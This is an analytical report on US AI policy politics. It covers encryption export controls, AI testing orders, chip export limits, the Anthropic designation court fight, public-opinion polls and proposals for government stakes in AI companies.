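In the early 1990s the State Department classified strong encryption as a munition, like tanks and missiles, and companies generally could not export mass-market software with keys longer than 40 bits. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, wanted to keep reading them. Companies that did not want to maintain two versions sometimes sold the weaker one in the United States too.

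In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise, the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls strongly but let government agencies hold copies of the keys for use with a court order. In a 1994 poll for Time and CNN, 80% of respondents opposed the chip once they had heard about it. Public opinion had little effect on the export rules, which officials could maintain without a vote in Congress. The people who had to be persuaded were in the executive branch, and they had access to classified evidence that critics could not see.

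The controls lasted until January 2000, when the administration dropped most of them. By then foreign companies were selling strong encryption, so the rules cost American firms sales without keeping the technology from anyone. A bill to end them had more than 250 sponsors in the House, over half its members. A federal appeals court had ruled in 1999 that encryption source code was protected speech, though it later agreed to rehear the case. Vice President Al Gore was running for president and had many supporters in the software industry.

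Business and privacy arguments for wider use of encryption won with help from a rival security argument. In 1996 a National Research Council committee, several of whose members had security clearances, concluded that wider use would on balance benefit the country, partly because it would protect banks, phone networks and company secrets from spies. Appeals to national security had blocked this option for most of a decade, and its supporters gained ground when they could make such appeals too.

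### Testing AI models

The Biden administration relied on a national security law for its main rule on advanced AI. An October 2023 executive order invoked the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents power over industry for national defense, to make developers report safety test results for their largest models. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office.

The Trump administration kept government testing of AI models but renamed the body responsible for it. Biden's Commerce Department had set up an AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that officials had long imposed regulation "under the guise of national security". CAISI nevertheless signed voluntary agreements with major developers to test models for cyber, biological and chemical risks before release.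 Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, notes that this process began under Biden and copied the safety institutes of other governments.

Trump was due to sign an order on AI testing on May 21, 2026, but postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The delay reportedly followed calls from David Sacks and technology executives. Trump also worried about weakening America's technological lead, according to PBS News' *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). He signed a narrower version on June 2.

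The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* has the NSA's director decide, partly on the basis of classified tests, which models have strong enough hacking abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers of these models may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners", which the government helps choose and which could include hospitals, banks and utilities. The order also states that nothing in this part authorizes mandatory licensing or permits for new models.

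Ropes & Gray (2026), another law firm, describes the order as formally voluntary but thinks its classified tests and review window are significant new mechanisms. A developer that wants government contracts may also find it awkward to refuse to take part. The order is still weaker than Biden's 2023 order on one point, because Biden's required developers to report their test results.

The security label made it possible for a Republican administration opposed to AI regulation to review models before release. It also narrowed the review to hacking, leaving out harms such as discrimination or job losses that do not fit easily under national security. The race with China, itself a security argument, had already helped delay the order and may have weakened it. Supporters and opponents of stricter testing both claimed to be protecting the country, and the president had to decide which danger worried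 him more.

Voters want more than the order provides. The AI Policy Institute, which favors stronger AI rules, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, a week after the signing (*AI Toplines*, 2026).

| Question | All | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support government testing for security risks | 59% | 56% | 65% | 56% |
| Support a formal safety review before release | 65% | 64% | 66% | 65% |
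| Prefer required to voluntary review | 65% | 70% | 62% | 62% |
| Support a bill requiring safety tests | 71% | 72% | 72% | 69% |

Respondents heard an argument on each side of the testing question, including the critics' warning about government influence over private companies. Republicans were more favorable than Democrats by 9 points, possibly because the question described testing that the Trump administration was already doing, which could have acted as a party cue. But with about 350 people in each party and the institute's weighting, the gap could also be due to chance. The smaller differences between questions are also hard to interpret, because the institute did not randomly assign the wording. The clearest finding is that about two-thirds of voters prefer required review, which the order bars its own powers from being used to impose, and that Republicans prefer it by more than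 two to one.

### Limits on chip exports

In October 2022 the Biden administration barred American companies from selling their most advanced AI chips to China without a license, arguing that the chips would help China's military. It needed no new law, because Congress had renewed the president's control over exports in the 2018 defense bill. Unlike most agencies, the Commerce Department can usually issue such rules without first asking for public comments.

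Export controls on AI chips have restricted the sales of American AI companies more directly than almost any other measure. If a rule had told Nvidia, the leading AI chipmaker, which American customers it could serve, critics would probably have called it socialist. The national security argument for the controls also prevented a good deal of public debate, because much of the evidence was secret.

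Appeals to national security did not settle whether the United States should sell advanced chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that selling to China would make the United States more secure by keeping Chinese developers dependent on American technology. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, but it reversed the decision in July. In August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from selling such chips to China. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, objected that the government should not have a financial incentive to sell China advanced technology. In December Trump announced that he would allow sales of a much stronger chip in exchange for a 25% share. Since then, policy has both loosened and tightened.

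The 15% payments are hard to reconcile with the original reason for the controls, because they do not make a chip any safer to sell to China. Either officials had changed their minds about the danger, or they were using a security power to raise money and bargain. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 64% of voters supported controls on sharing AI software and hardware with China, Russia and other adversaries, including 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats. A Republican president was relaxing controls that Republican voters supported somewhat more than Democratic voters did.

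### The Anthropic designation

The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, had used Anthropic's AI model Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two, because it thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do for surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and that no supplier could have a veto over the military.

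The facts of the dispute come mostly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government and its contractors, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to designate it essential to national security and make it provide Claude without restrictions. He was prepared to use national security as grounds for either measure.

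Anthropic refused. On the afternoon of February 27, the administration gave it both partisan labels and a security designation. Trump called it a "radical left, woke company" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then attacked its "ideological whims" and announced that no military contractor could do any business with it.

Formal notices followed in early March under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in two courts. Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on August 27. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

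| Point in dispute | California, August | Washington, D.C., September |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose a risk under the law | "An adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Whether Anthropic could interfere | It cannot access, change or shut down a model once the department has it | Limits built into Claude had stopped tasks that government users requested |
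| Why the department acted | To punish Anthropic for criticizing it in public | Because Anthropic refused a contract term the department thought essential |
| Whether Anthropic got a fair process | No, it should have had a chance to respond first | Yes, it got prompt notice and a chance to respond afterward |

The laws differ, so both rulings on the designations could be right, but the judges' views of the motive are much harder to reconcile. Lin relied on the officials' public attacks and on the department's behavior. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, one of his under secretaries wrote to Anthropic about a new contract that "we are very close here", and in April the government was discussing how to use Anthropic's new model, Mythos. The D.C. Circuit relied on a separate dispute about the use of Claude in an overseas military operation, which it thought had left the department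 unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Lin had looked at the same incident and noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department he had no objection to the operation.

Much of the D.C. case depended on the word "manipulate". Anthropic argued that the law covered hostile acts, such as a foreign company hiding a flaw in a product. The majority read the word to mean controlling something skillfully, with no bad motive required. In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in the case, describes Judge Karen Henderson's dissent. She thought the law was about intentional subversion by deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce license terms the department finds too restrictive.

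The judges on the D.C. panel were the audience here, and they deferred heavily to the speaker. In April they refused to suspend the designation, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference with the military's choice of AI during an armed conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The partisan label seems to have been less persuasive. The libertarian Cato Institute, conservative business groups and Panetta, among others, supported Anthropic in court. The D.C. ruling lists one outside brief for the government, from a fellow at the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank. Henderson, who dissented, is a Republican appointee.

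Lin pointed out that the department could have stopped buying Claude without labeling Anthropic a risk. The label let the department act before hearing from Anthropic and bar contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. It also gave the department more leverage over suppliers who want to limit how the military uses AI, although Congress could still set such limits by law. In October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018.

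### Polls on the race with China

Politicians who want fewer AI rules often argue that rules would let China win. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) of 1,690 American adults suggests that people worry more about other things.

| AI-related concern | Very concerned | Somewhat | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks on hospitals, power grids and the like | 51% | 39% | 10% |
| Help with biological or chemical weapons | 48% | 39% | 13% |
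| Job losses | 47% | 40% | 13% |
| AI that humans can no longer control | 46% | 39% | 15% |
| AI speeding up more powerful AI unpredictably | 43% | 43% | 14% |
| The United States falling behind China | 25% | 40% | 35% |

About 30% of people aged 50 and over were very concerned about falling behind, compared with 16% of those under 30. Verasight did not publish results by party. Some respondents may have been less concerned because they thought the United States was well ahead, and they might worry more if it lost the lead.

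An AI Policy Institute poll appears to show the opposite. When asked to choose a priority, 71% of voters chose keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and maintaining its strategic advantage, while 17% chose giving developers freedom to innovate. But the question combined two goals and set them against developers' freedom, which the race with China is usually supposed to justify. People can want to keep AI away from China without wanting American companies to move faster. In the same poll, 55% supported shared safety standards with other countries and 26% opposed them, even though respondents had read that such agreements could slow the United States while China continued. Republicans supported them by 49% to 33%.

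A poll reported in Politico's May 2026 story *Poll* asked people to choose between safety and speed. Trump voters who consider themselves part of his MAGA movement divided evenly, with 42% preferring safe and well-regulated AI even if China developed faster and 42% preferring to beat China even with fewer safeguards. Among his other voters, 54% chose safety. Only 13% of all Trump voters wanted the federal government to leave AI to the market.

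Among Trump voters outside MAGA, 51% expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates, compared with 42% of MAGA voters. On whether the administration had done enough to keep the country ahead, 43% of the non-MAGA group thought it had, compared with 55% of MAGA voters. Party cues would produce this pattern, since the voters closest to Trump are also closest to his position. It could also arise if people who already shared his views on technology were more likely to join the movement. In either case, less than half of even his most loyal voters support the White House's main argument against strict rules.

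## Government shareholdings in Intel and AI companies

The Trump administration also gave national security as its reason for buying part of Intel in August 2025. In June 2026 Bernie Sanders proposed that the public own half of every large AI company. Because a Republican president and a democratic socialist both backed government shareholding within a year, it is a good case for asking how much a policy's sponsor matters, although they did not propose the same thing.

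### What the government bought

The Commerce Department agreed to buy 433.3 million Intel shares at $20.47 each, about $4 below that day's market price. The purchase, worth about $8.9 billion, gave the government 9.9% of Intel and made it the largest shareholder. Intel was already due the money, mostly from CHIPS Act grants that the government had promised but not paid, and the rest from a Pentagon program to make secure chips.

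The government's stake in Intel is formally passive. It has no board seat or right to inside information and must vote with Intel's board on most matters, according to Intel's securities filings as summarized in Fortune's *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (2026). The Commerce Department received about two-thirds of the shares at once, and the rest are held in escrow until Intel meets milestones in the Pentagon program. The government also received a warrant to buy roughly another 5% at $20 a share if Intel gives up majority control of its factories within five years. The warrant makes it expensive for Intel to sell the factories, the decision officials cared about most.

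A president can also influence a chipmaker without the government owning shares in it. The government buys chips, sets tariffs on them and licenses their export. Two weeks before the deal, Trump publicly told Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said the government did not plan to interfere in companies it partly owned.

The Intel shareholders suing to undo the deal argue that officials had no right to demand shares in exchange for grants the Biden administration had awarded. Laura Taylor-Kale, who ran industrial base policy at the Pentagon under Biden, welcomed the suit in *Trump administration's dealing in companies is on shaky ground* (2026) because she thought the shareholders were doing what Congress seemed unable to do.

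The administration has repeated the Intel deal many times. The Cato Institute counted stakes in about 20 private companies in early June 2026. Stoll's *Trump Admin Eyes Government Stakes In 7 More Companies* reports that seven more companies in the AI supply chain, including the chipmaker GlobalFoundries, signed letters of intent in July. On December 1, CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* (2026) cited a report that Trump had raised the idea of investing in Nvidia. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had ruled that out in August 2025, telling an interviewer that Nvidia did not need financial support, Reuters reported. The administration has often presented its stakes as a smart way to help companies in trouble and earn a return for taxpayers, but Nvidia is not in trouble.

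### Polls on the Intel deal

Pollsters asked about the purchase within days, and the answers varied widely.

| Poll | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PUP Research, August 2025 | Stakes in national security companies that receive taxpayer money | 62% in favor; 83% of Republicans in favor, 51% of Democrats against |
| Napolitan News Service, August 2025 | The Intel deal, as announced by Trump | 43% in favor, 38% opposed |
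| Napolitan News Service, same survey | A "significant ownership stake" in a private company | 23% appropriate, 56% not |
| Cygnal, September 2025 | Stakes in private companies | Republicans 44% in favor, 36% opposed |
| FGS Global, September 2025 | Concerns about such interventions, chosen from a list | 8% of Republicans worried about a shift toward socialism |

PUP Research surveyed 600 people online on the day Trump announced the deal (The Washington Times, 2025). The question mentioned national security and public money, both reasons to say yes, and seems to have offered no undecided option. With perhaps 200 people in each party, the Democrats' answers were too close to an even split to show a majority either way. The 83% support among Republicans is much too high to be due to chance, and it came while conservative critics were calling the deal a step toward socialism.

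Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2025) asked the same people both questions, so at least 20% of voters must have favored the Intel deal without calling large stakes appropriate in general. Trump's name might explain this, because it appeared only in the Intel question. But the Intel question also described a "financially troubled" company handing over stock for about $9 billion in grants, which sounds like a fair trade, while the general question didn't mention anything taxpayers would get. The word "significant" may also have suggested more than 10%. Approval of the deal also did not amount to approval of lasting ownership, since 43% wanted the government to sell its Intel shares as quickly as possible and 32% wanted it to keep them and influence the company.

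Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, surveyed 1,500 likely voters. Its release, *Optimism Drops, While Trump & GOP Maintain Issue Trust with Midterm Voters* (2025), called the Republican plurality for government stakes "somewhat shocking". Republicans became more favorable when the question presented a stake as vital to the national interest. The firm wrote that support "surges" among voters generally when they learn that the money for Intel came from the "Biden-era" CHIPS program. It listed Democrats at +40 net and swing voters at +50 but did not make clear whether those are levels of support or gains. Either Biden's name or the news that the money was already committed could have reassured Democrats.

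*Steel Yourselves*, by the public relations firm FGS Global, draws on a panel of Americans who follow the news closely, so it does not represent all Republicans. About a quarter of the Republicans on the panel thought government stakes undermined the free market, compared with 73% of Democrats, a reversal of the parties' usual positions. When panelists learned that Sanders and the investor Mark Cuban supported the Intel deal, Democrats' views barely changed. Some Republicans became more favorable, reasoning that a policy must be good if even a well-known critic of Trump liked it. This fits the idea that people treat a surprising endorsement as evidence.

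Sanders's support was not very surprising, because in 2022 he had offered an amendment requiring companies that took CHIPS money to give the government shares or warrants in return.

These polls suggest that Trump's sponsorship probably raised Republican support for government shareholding, but none of them isolates the effect of his name. That would take a split-sample experiment in which half the respondents read that "President Trump" had bought the stake and the other half read that "the government" had. Even that experiment might underestimate the effect, because respondents who had followed the news would think of Trump whether or not the question named him. In the Napolitan survey, 54% of voters had followed the Intel news at least somewhat closely.

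### Sanders's stock tax

Sanders announced his plan in early June 2026 and released the text on June 18. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would apply to any company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI, including AI data centers, the chips and other equipment in them, advanced robotics, and models trained with at least 10^25 computing operations. It would therefore cover Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, and probably Intel.

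The tax is a compulsory issue of new shares. A company with 100 million shares would create another 100 million and give them to the Treasury. The government would then own half the company without paying anything, and existing shareholders' stakes would halve. The company would have to issue the same proportion of every class of share, so founders could not keep control through shares with extra votes. Sanders calls the tax "one-time", but each time the company later issued shares, including to employees, it would have to give the government an equal number. Firms with other businesses, such as Google, would have to split off their AI operations, and the tax would apply only to the AI part.

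A sovereign wealth fund, meaning a state-owned investment fund whose returns go to the public or the treasury, would hold the shares. Seven commissioners would manage it. The president would choose them from lists drawn up by House and Senate leaders, with no more than four from one party. The commission would vote the shares and elect as many directors as those votes allowed. Exactly half the votes is enough to block a decision but not to win one alone. The directors it elected would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. They could do so even against the company's financial interests, and shareholders could not sue them for it.

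Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and would pay out 5% a year. That is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each of roughly 340 million Americans. The payment is uncertain because Congress would have to appropriate the money and could spend it on health care or housing instead. It is also unclear where the cash would come from, since the bill bars payments that would force the fund to sell shares, and fast-growing AI companies pay small dividends or none. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that OpenAI's internal documents projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026.

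Sanders told the Associated Press that the public would not lose money even if the AI boom collapsed (Newsday, 2026). This is true in that the government would pay nothing for its shares, and the bill also prohibits using the fund for bailouts. But households that relied on the payments could still see them fall. The bill's findings cite Alaska's oil fund, whose annual dividend dropped from $3,284 per person in 2022 to $1,312 in 2023.

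Mollenkamp (2026), in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, judged the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. Democrats take control in January, and because Sanders wrote the bill as a tax, he could try to avoid a filibuster by putting it in a budget measure. However, Senate rules keep provisions that are not mainly about money out of such measures, so the bill's requirements for directors might have to be dropped. Trump could also veto the measure.

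### Voluntary shares

Three days after the bill's announcement, Trump told reporters that Americans could become partners in AI companies and that it would be "a beautiful thing". He was talking about negotiated stakes and did not say how large they would be. When a reporter brought up Sanders, Trump said the two of them had "certain things that aren't that far apart" on economics. He also gave a political reason, saying that if Americans benefited from AI's success, "they're going to like it better".

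Trump did not get the idea from Sanders. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pitched it to him in early 2025, before the Intel deal, according to NOTUS reporting summarized in *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'* (Ma, 2026). In April 2026 OpenAI published a paper whose title used the term "industrial policy", which few companies would have chosen in the 1980s. *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen a stake in growth driven by AI.

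OpenAI's proposal for a 5 percent government stake became public in July. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6* describes a plan under which all the leading labs would contribute. Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would join. PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported the same month that Anthropic had not discussed a government stake with the administration, although the company had earlier raised the idea of national wealth funds with stakes in AI.

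| | Sanders | Trump | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 50% | Not specified | 5% |
| How the public gets the shares | Companies must issue them | Negotiation | Companies volunteer them |
| Who would vote them | A commission with public goals | Not settled | Not settled |
| Use of the returns | Payments to households, public services | Possibly payments to households | A stake for every citizen |

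Axios calculated that a 2% stake in a company worth $3 trillion is worth $60 billion. A 50% stake would be worth $1.5 trillion. A small stake could also work against Sanders's aim of letting the public "slow it down", because a government that profits when AI companies grow has a reason to go easy on them. Sanders suspects the companies of offering about 5% to "buy off the public".

### Who objected

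Some of the sharpest Republican critics of Trump's idea were people close to him. David Sacks warned that government ownership of AI would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already under way. He feared that a central government AI could rewrite history, enforce ideological conformity and make benefits conditional on approved behavior, and that conservatives would be likely targets. But he also conceded that the Sanders plan appealed to many conservatives. He blamed AI executives for frightening people about jobs, and wrote that he could "almost support" the plan "as a stupidity tax".

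Republican senators gave several reasons for opposing Trump's plan, according to NOTUS reporting cited in AlterNet's *Republicans freak out over Trump's 'socialism push'* (2026). Ted Cruz, who chairs the committee that handles most technology bills, objected to the government holding any shares in private companies. Josh Hawley, who wants much stricter rules for AI firms, thought the plan would combine the worst of big bureaucrats and "the Big Tech monopolist". Mike Rounds worried that the government would favor the products of companies it partly owned. A Republican aide expected almost all Senate Republicans to oppose the plan.

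None of the senators quoted used the word "socialism". Vance Ginn, a former White House economist, did, writing that he was glad to see Cruz and Hawley agree on "this bad AI socialism push by Trump". Elected Republicans may have been reluctant to use the word against their party's leader because Republicans so often use it as an insult. Their opposition was mild and had not stopped his administration from buying shares in other companies.

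Free-market organizations were more consistent. The Cato Institute opposed both Trump's and Sanders's plans and predicted in June that Republican criticism of Sanders would "ring hollow" after the party's muted response to Trump. The R Street Institute urged the country to reject government control of AI whatever the reason for it. The Competitive Enterprise Institute and the editors of *The Wall Street Journal* had criticized the Intel purchase. The president's party made no visible difference to these critics, who can be consistent more easily than politicians because they don't have to win Republican primaries.

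Sanders's allies also avoided the word. MoveOn, a large progressive group, wrote in its petition *Tell Congress* (2026) of putting AI's wealth "directly into the hands of the American people" and making AI work for everyone, not only billionaires. Some progressives were also becoming interested in the shares Trump had already bought. Mueller (2026), in *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too*, reported in October that they were considering how to use such stakes for their own goals, with an eye on the 2028 election. Cato had warned that this could happen.

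### Whether "socialism" is accurate

Critics of Sanders's plan have a good argument that "socialism" is the right name for it, though supporters can dismiss the term as a scare word. *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026), in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, describes the bill as a "socialist vision" for the industry.

The textbook definition of socialism depends on who owns the means of production. If AI takes over as much work as Sanders expects, data centers, chips and models will be among the most important means of production in the country, and his bill would put half of them in a public fund. The government would take its half by law, without paying for it. It would also use its votes for social goals, and the bill would free its directors from the duty to put the company's financial interests first. That duty is the main legal difference between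 a private company and a public agency.

The plan would also cover the whole industry. The federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority sells power alongside hundreds of private utilities, so customers and investors can compare the two. Under the bill, a new AI company would have to hand over half its shares once its sales passed $200 million, so no large private competitor would remain for comparison. Sanders calls himself a democratic socialist, so critics who call the plan socialist are not inventing the label. On this argument, "sovereign wealth fund" is the misleading label because it suggests an ordinary investor.

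The best reply to the charge of socialism is that private shareholders would keep half of each company, the companies would still compete and set their own prices, and the bill forbids the commission to coordinate its votes in rival firms. These terms rule out the central planning most people associate with socialism. Norway's state owns two-thirds of the oil company Equinor, and few people would call Norway's economy socialist.

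The British economist James Meade proposed something close to Sanders's plan in the 1980s. He wanted the state to own about half of the shares in the country's businesses and pay citizens a "social dividend" from the profits. He called this "topsy-turvy nationalization" because the state would get income from companies but leave their management in private hands. Sanders wants the state to have both the income and a say in management, so his plan is closer to the ordinary meaning of socialism.

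The same test gives different results for other forms of public ownership.

| Form | What the government owns | What it can decide | Fit with the textbook definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive 10% stake (Intel) | A tenth of one company | Little, since it votes with the board | Weak |
| Golden share (U.S. Steel) | One special share with no claim on profits | It can veto plant closures and moves abroad | Weak on ownership, stronger on control |
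| 50% stock tax (Sanders) | Half of every large company in an industry | It can block decisions and elect directors | Strongest of the four |
| Alaska-style fund | Small holdings in many companies | Almost nothing | Weak |

The golden share in U.S. Steel is the hardest to classify. Trump obtained it in June 2025 as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. It earns the government nothing, but it gives the president more say over U.S. Steel than the government's 10% stake gives him over Intel. It falls outside definitions of socialism based on ownership, but people who worry mainly about political control of business have more reason to worry about it than about the Intel stake.

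Alaska's fund, by contrast, invests part of the state's oil revenue in companies around the world and pays residents a yearly dividend, and it does not try to run the companies. The state's ownership of the land under its largest oil fields is the part of Alaska's system that best fits the definition of socialism, though few Alaskans would call it that. A Republican governor, Jay Hammond, championed the fund, and both parties have defended the dividend since.

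So the word fits Sanders's bill much better than it fits Trump's purchases. A critic could reasonably apply it only to the bill, but would then need a different objection to the purchases, such as Klaassen's (2026) argument in *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* that Trump's stakes, unlike earlier bailouts, are bids for control with no plan to sell. The Treasury owned about 60% of General Motors after its 2009 bankruptcy, a far larger share than it holds in Intel, but it had sold everything by the end of 2013.

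### Sanders's name in a split-sample experiment

On June 18 and 19, just as Sanders released his bill, Verasight, a survey company founded by academic researchers, tested the effect of his name. Half of its respondents, chosen at random, read that "Senator Bernie Sanders" wanted a law to make AI companies hand over half their shares to "a fund owned by the American public". The other half read the same sentence with "a Senator" in place of his name. Both groups chose from the same four answers.

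| Answer | "A Senator" (849 people) | "Senator Bernie Sanders" (841 people) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly support | 21% | 24% | +3 |
| Somewhat support | 48% | 40% | −8 |
| Somewhat oppose | 20% | 21% | +1 |
| Strongly oppose | 12% | 15% | +3 |
| All support | 69% | 64% | −5 |

Sanders's name seems to have cost the proposal 5 points, but that could still be chance. Verasight gives a margin of error of 2.8 points for its full sample of 1,690, while a simple random sample of that size would have a margin of about 2.4. The difference comes from weighting, which makes a sample behave like a smaller one. The square of 2.8 divided by 2.4 is nearly 1.4, the design effect, so the roughly 845 people who saw each version count as about 610. The margin of error on the gap is then

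1.96 × √(0.64 × 0.36 / 610 + 0.69 × 0.31 / 610) ≈ 0.053,

or about 5 points either way. The true effect of the name could be almost nothing or a loss of about 10 points.

The individual answers show a clearer change than total support, which combines strong and mild support. "Somewhat support" fell by 8 points, more than its margin of error of about 5.5 points. Strong support and strong opposition each rose by 3 points, too little to be reliable separately, but the share of people with a strong view in either direction rose from 33% to 39%, slightly more than chance would usually produce. Naming Sanders probably made some mild supporters enthusiastic and drove others away.

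The effect was largest among Republicans. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports that 59% of them supported the proposal when it came from an unnamed senator and 48% when it came from Sanders. With perhaps 300 Republicans per version, the margin of error on that 11-point gap is about 9 points, so the gap is probably real but could be small. If Republicans were about 40% of the sample, their lower support for the Sanders version accounts for nearly all of the overall decline, and support among everyone else combined hardly changed. Verasight did not publish figures for Democrats and independents on the Sanders version, which would show whether his name raised support in either group.

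The results by age are a reason for caution. Support among people under 30 was 81% without Sanders's name and 69% with it, the largest fall of any age group. Among people aged 30 to 49, it was 69% in both versions. It would be odd if Sanders's name put off young people in particular, since he has long been popular with young voters. Each group is so small that some of these differences are bound to be noise.

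The most striking result is the high support in both versions of the question. Nearly half of Republicans backed a plan to take half the stock of the country's AI companies when they knew it came from Sanders. That is hard to believe as a forecast, and the wording of the question helps explain it. Respondents read no argument against the plan. They were not told that existing shareholders, including many people's pension funds, would lose half their holdings, or that companies might move abroad, a risk raised by analysts quoted in The Center Square. The question also left out the commission and its power over company decisions. Supporters might add that it left out the $1,000 payments too.

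Respondents also could not say that they were unsure. When Verasight offered that option on other questions, a third were unsure why AI companies propose regulations, and 35% were unsure whether the government or the companies should have the final say on safety. If a similar share had chosen it on the stock question, support would have been well below 69%. Earlier questions had asked about job losses, weapons and AI escaping human control, which may have made respondents less sympathetic to AI companies.

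The experiment tested the effect of Sanders's name rather than the word "socialist", although the two are hard to separate. OpenAI's name might be no better, since only 9% of respondents thought that AI companies propose regulation mainly to protect the public, while 43% thought they do it mainly to benefit themselves. Verasight did not test a version with Trump's name, which would have been the most useful comparison for Republicans, who liked his Intel deal and disliked most Democratic plans for business.

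### "The public" and "the government"

CNBC's All-America survey in July 2026 found voters wary of government ownership, weeks after Verasight found about two-thirds in favor of a public stake in AI companies. Opinion may have shifted a little in between, but the difference in wording is a better explanation. "A fund owned by the American public" suggests that the respondent would own something, while "government ownership" suggests officials running a business and, in 2026, a particular president directing them.

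In one of the Intel polls, a Napolitan survey, 23% called it appropriate for "the federal government" to take a large stake in a private company, while 69% supported the unnamed senator's much more drastic plan for AI. The surveys were ten months apart and asked about different industries, and Napolitan let people say they were unsure, so the 46-point gap does not measure the effect of any one phrase. But the pattern resembles Gallup's finding on "free enterprise" and "capitalism". An experiment could settle how much the wording matters by randomly assigning respondents to read the same AI proposal with either "the public" or "the government" in it, along with the strongest argument on each side.

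When the Center for Strategic Politics polled voters on public ownership of AI in September 2026, it surveyed only Democrats, who already supported the idea more than any other group. In the version of Verasight's question that didn't mention Sanders, 82% of Democrats supported the stock transfer. Polling Democrats is useful to a candidate preparing for the party's 2028 primaries, but it gives little guidance to a senator who needs Republican votes, because it leaves out the voters whom Sanders's name seemed to put off.

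## How legislators and parties came to divide over AI

Sanders's stock tax was associated with one side from the day he announced it. Most AI bills start without that disadvantage. When Idaho legislators voted in 2019 on software that predicts which defendants will miss their court dates, neither party had a position on it. Within two years, Colorado legislators were splitting by party on a bill about AI in insurance.

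### Four triggers and subsystem shopping

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, studied what makes a new issue partisan. They identify four features of a bill that can set off party loyalties, which they call partisan triggers: the problem it is presented as solving, the tool it uses, the people who take part in the debate, and the established policy area it falls under. Each row below gives two forms that a bill on hiring software could take.

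| Trigger | Less likely to divide the parties | More likely to divide them |
|---|---|---|
| Problem definition | Applicants don't know that software is judging them | The software rejects too many Black applicants |
| Policy tool | Employers must notify applicants | Employers must report applicants' race to the state |
| Participants | University researchers testify | Civil rights groups testify against business lobbies |
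| Policy area | Privacy | Civil rights |

Political scientists call an established policy area, with its own committees, lobbyists and habits, a subsystem. Subsystem shopping means moving a new issue into whichever subsystem has the most favorable politics. It resembles venue shopping, in which advocates look for a more favorable institution, such as a court instead of a legislature. A bill's sponsor can do it only while the issue doesn't yet belong to a particular subsystem. Abortion was already too established an issue for this, but in 2019 a sponsor could present a bill about AI in bail hearings as a matter of crime, race, privacy or government computers.

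### How early state laws kept or lost Republican votes

Jacobson and colleagues traced votes, hearings and testimony for AI regulations that three states enacted between 2019 and 2022.

| Law | What it did | How Republicans voted |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Opened the records behind bail software to the public | All in favor |
| Illinois, 2019 | Made employers tell applicants, and get consent, before AI reviewed their video interviews | Broadly in favor |
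| Illinois, 2021 | Made employers who let AI alone choose interviewees report applicants' race and ethnicity | A small group against |
| Colorado, 2021 | Made insurers test their pricing systems for discrimination and report the results | Against, on a party-line vote |
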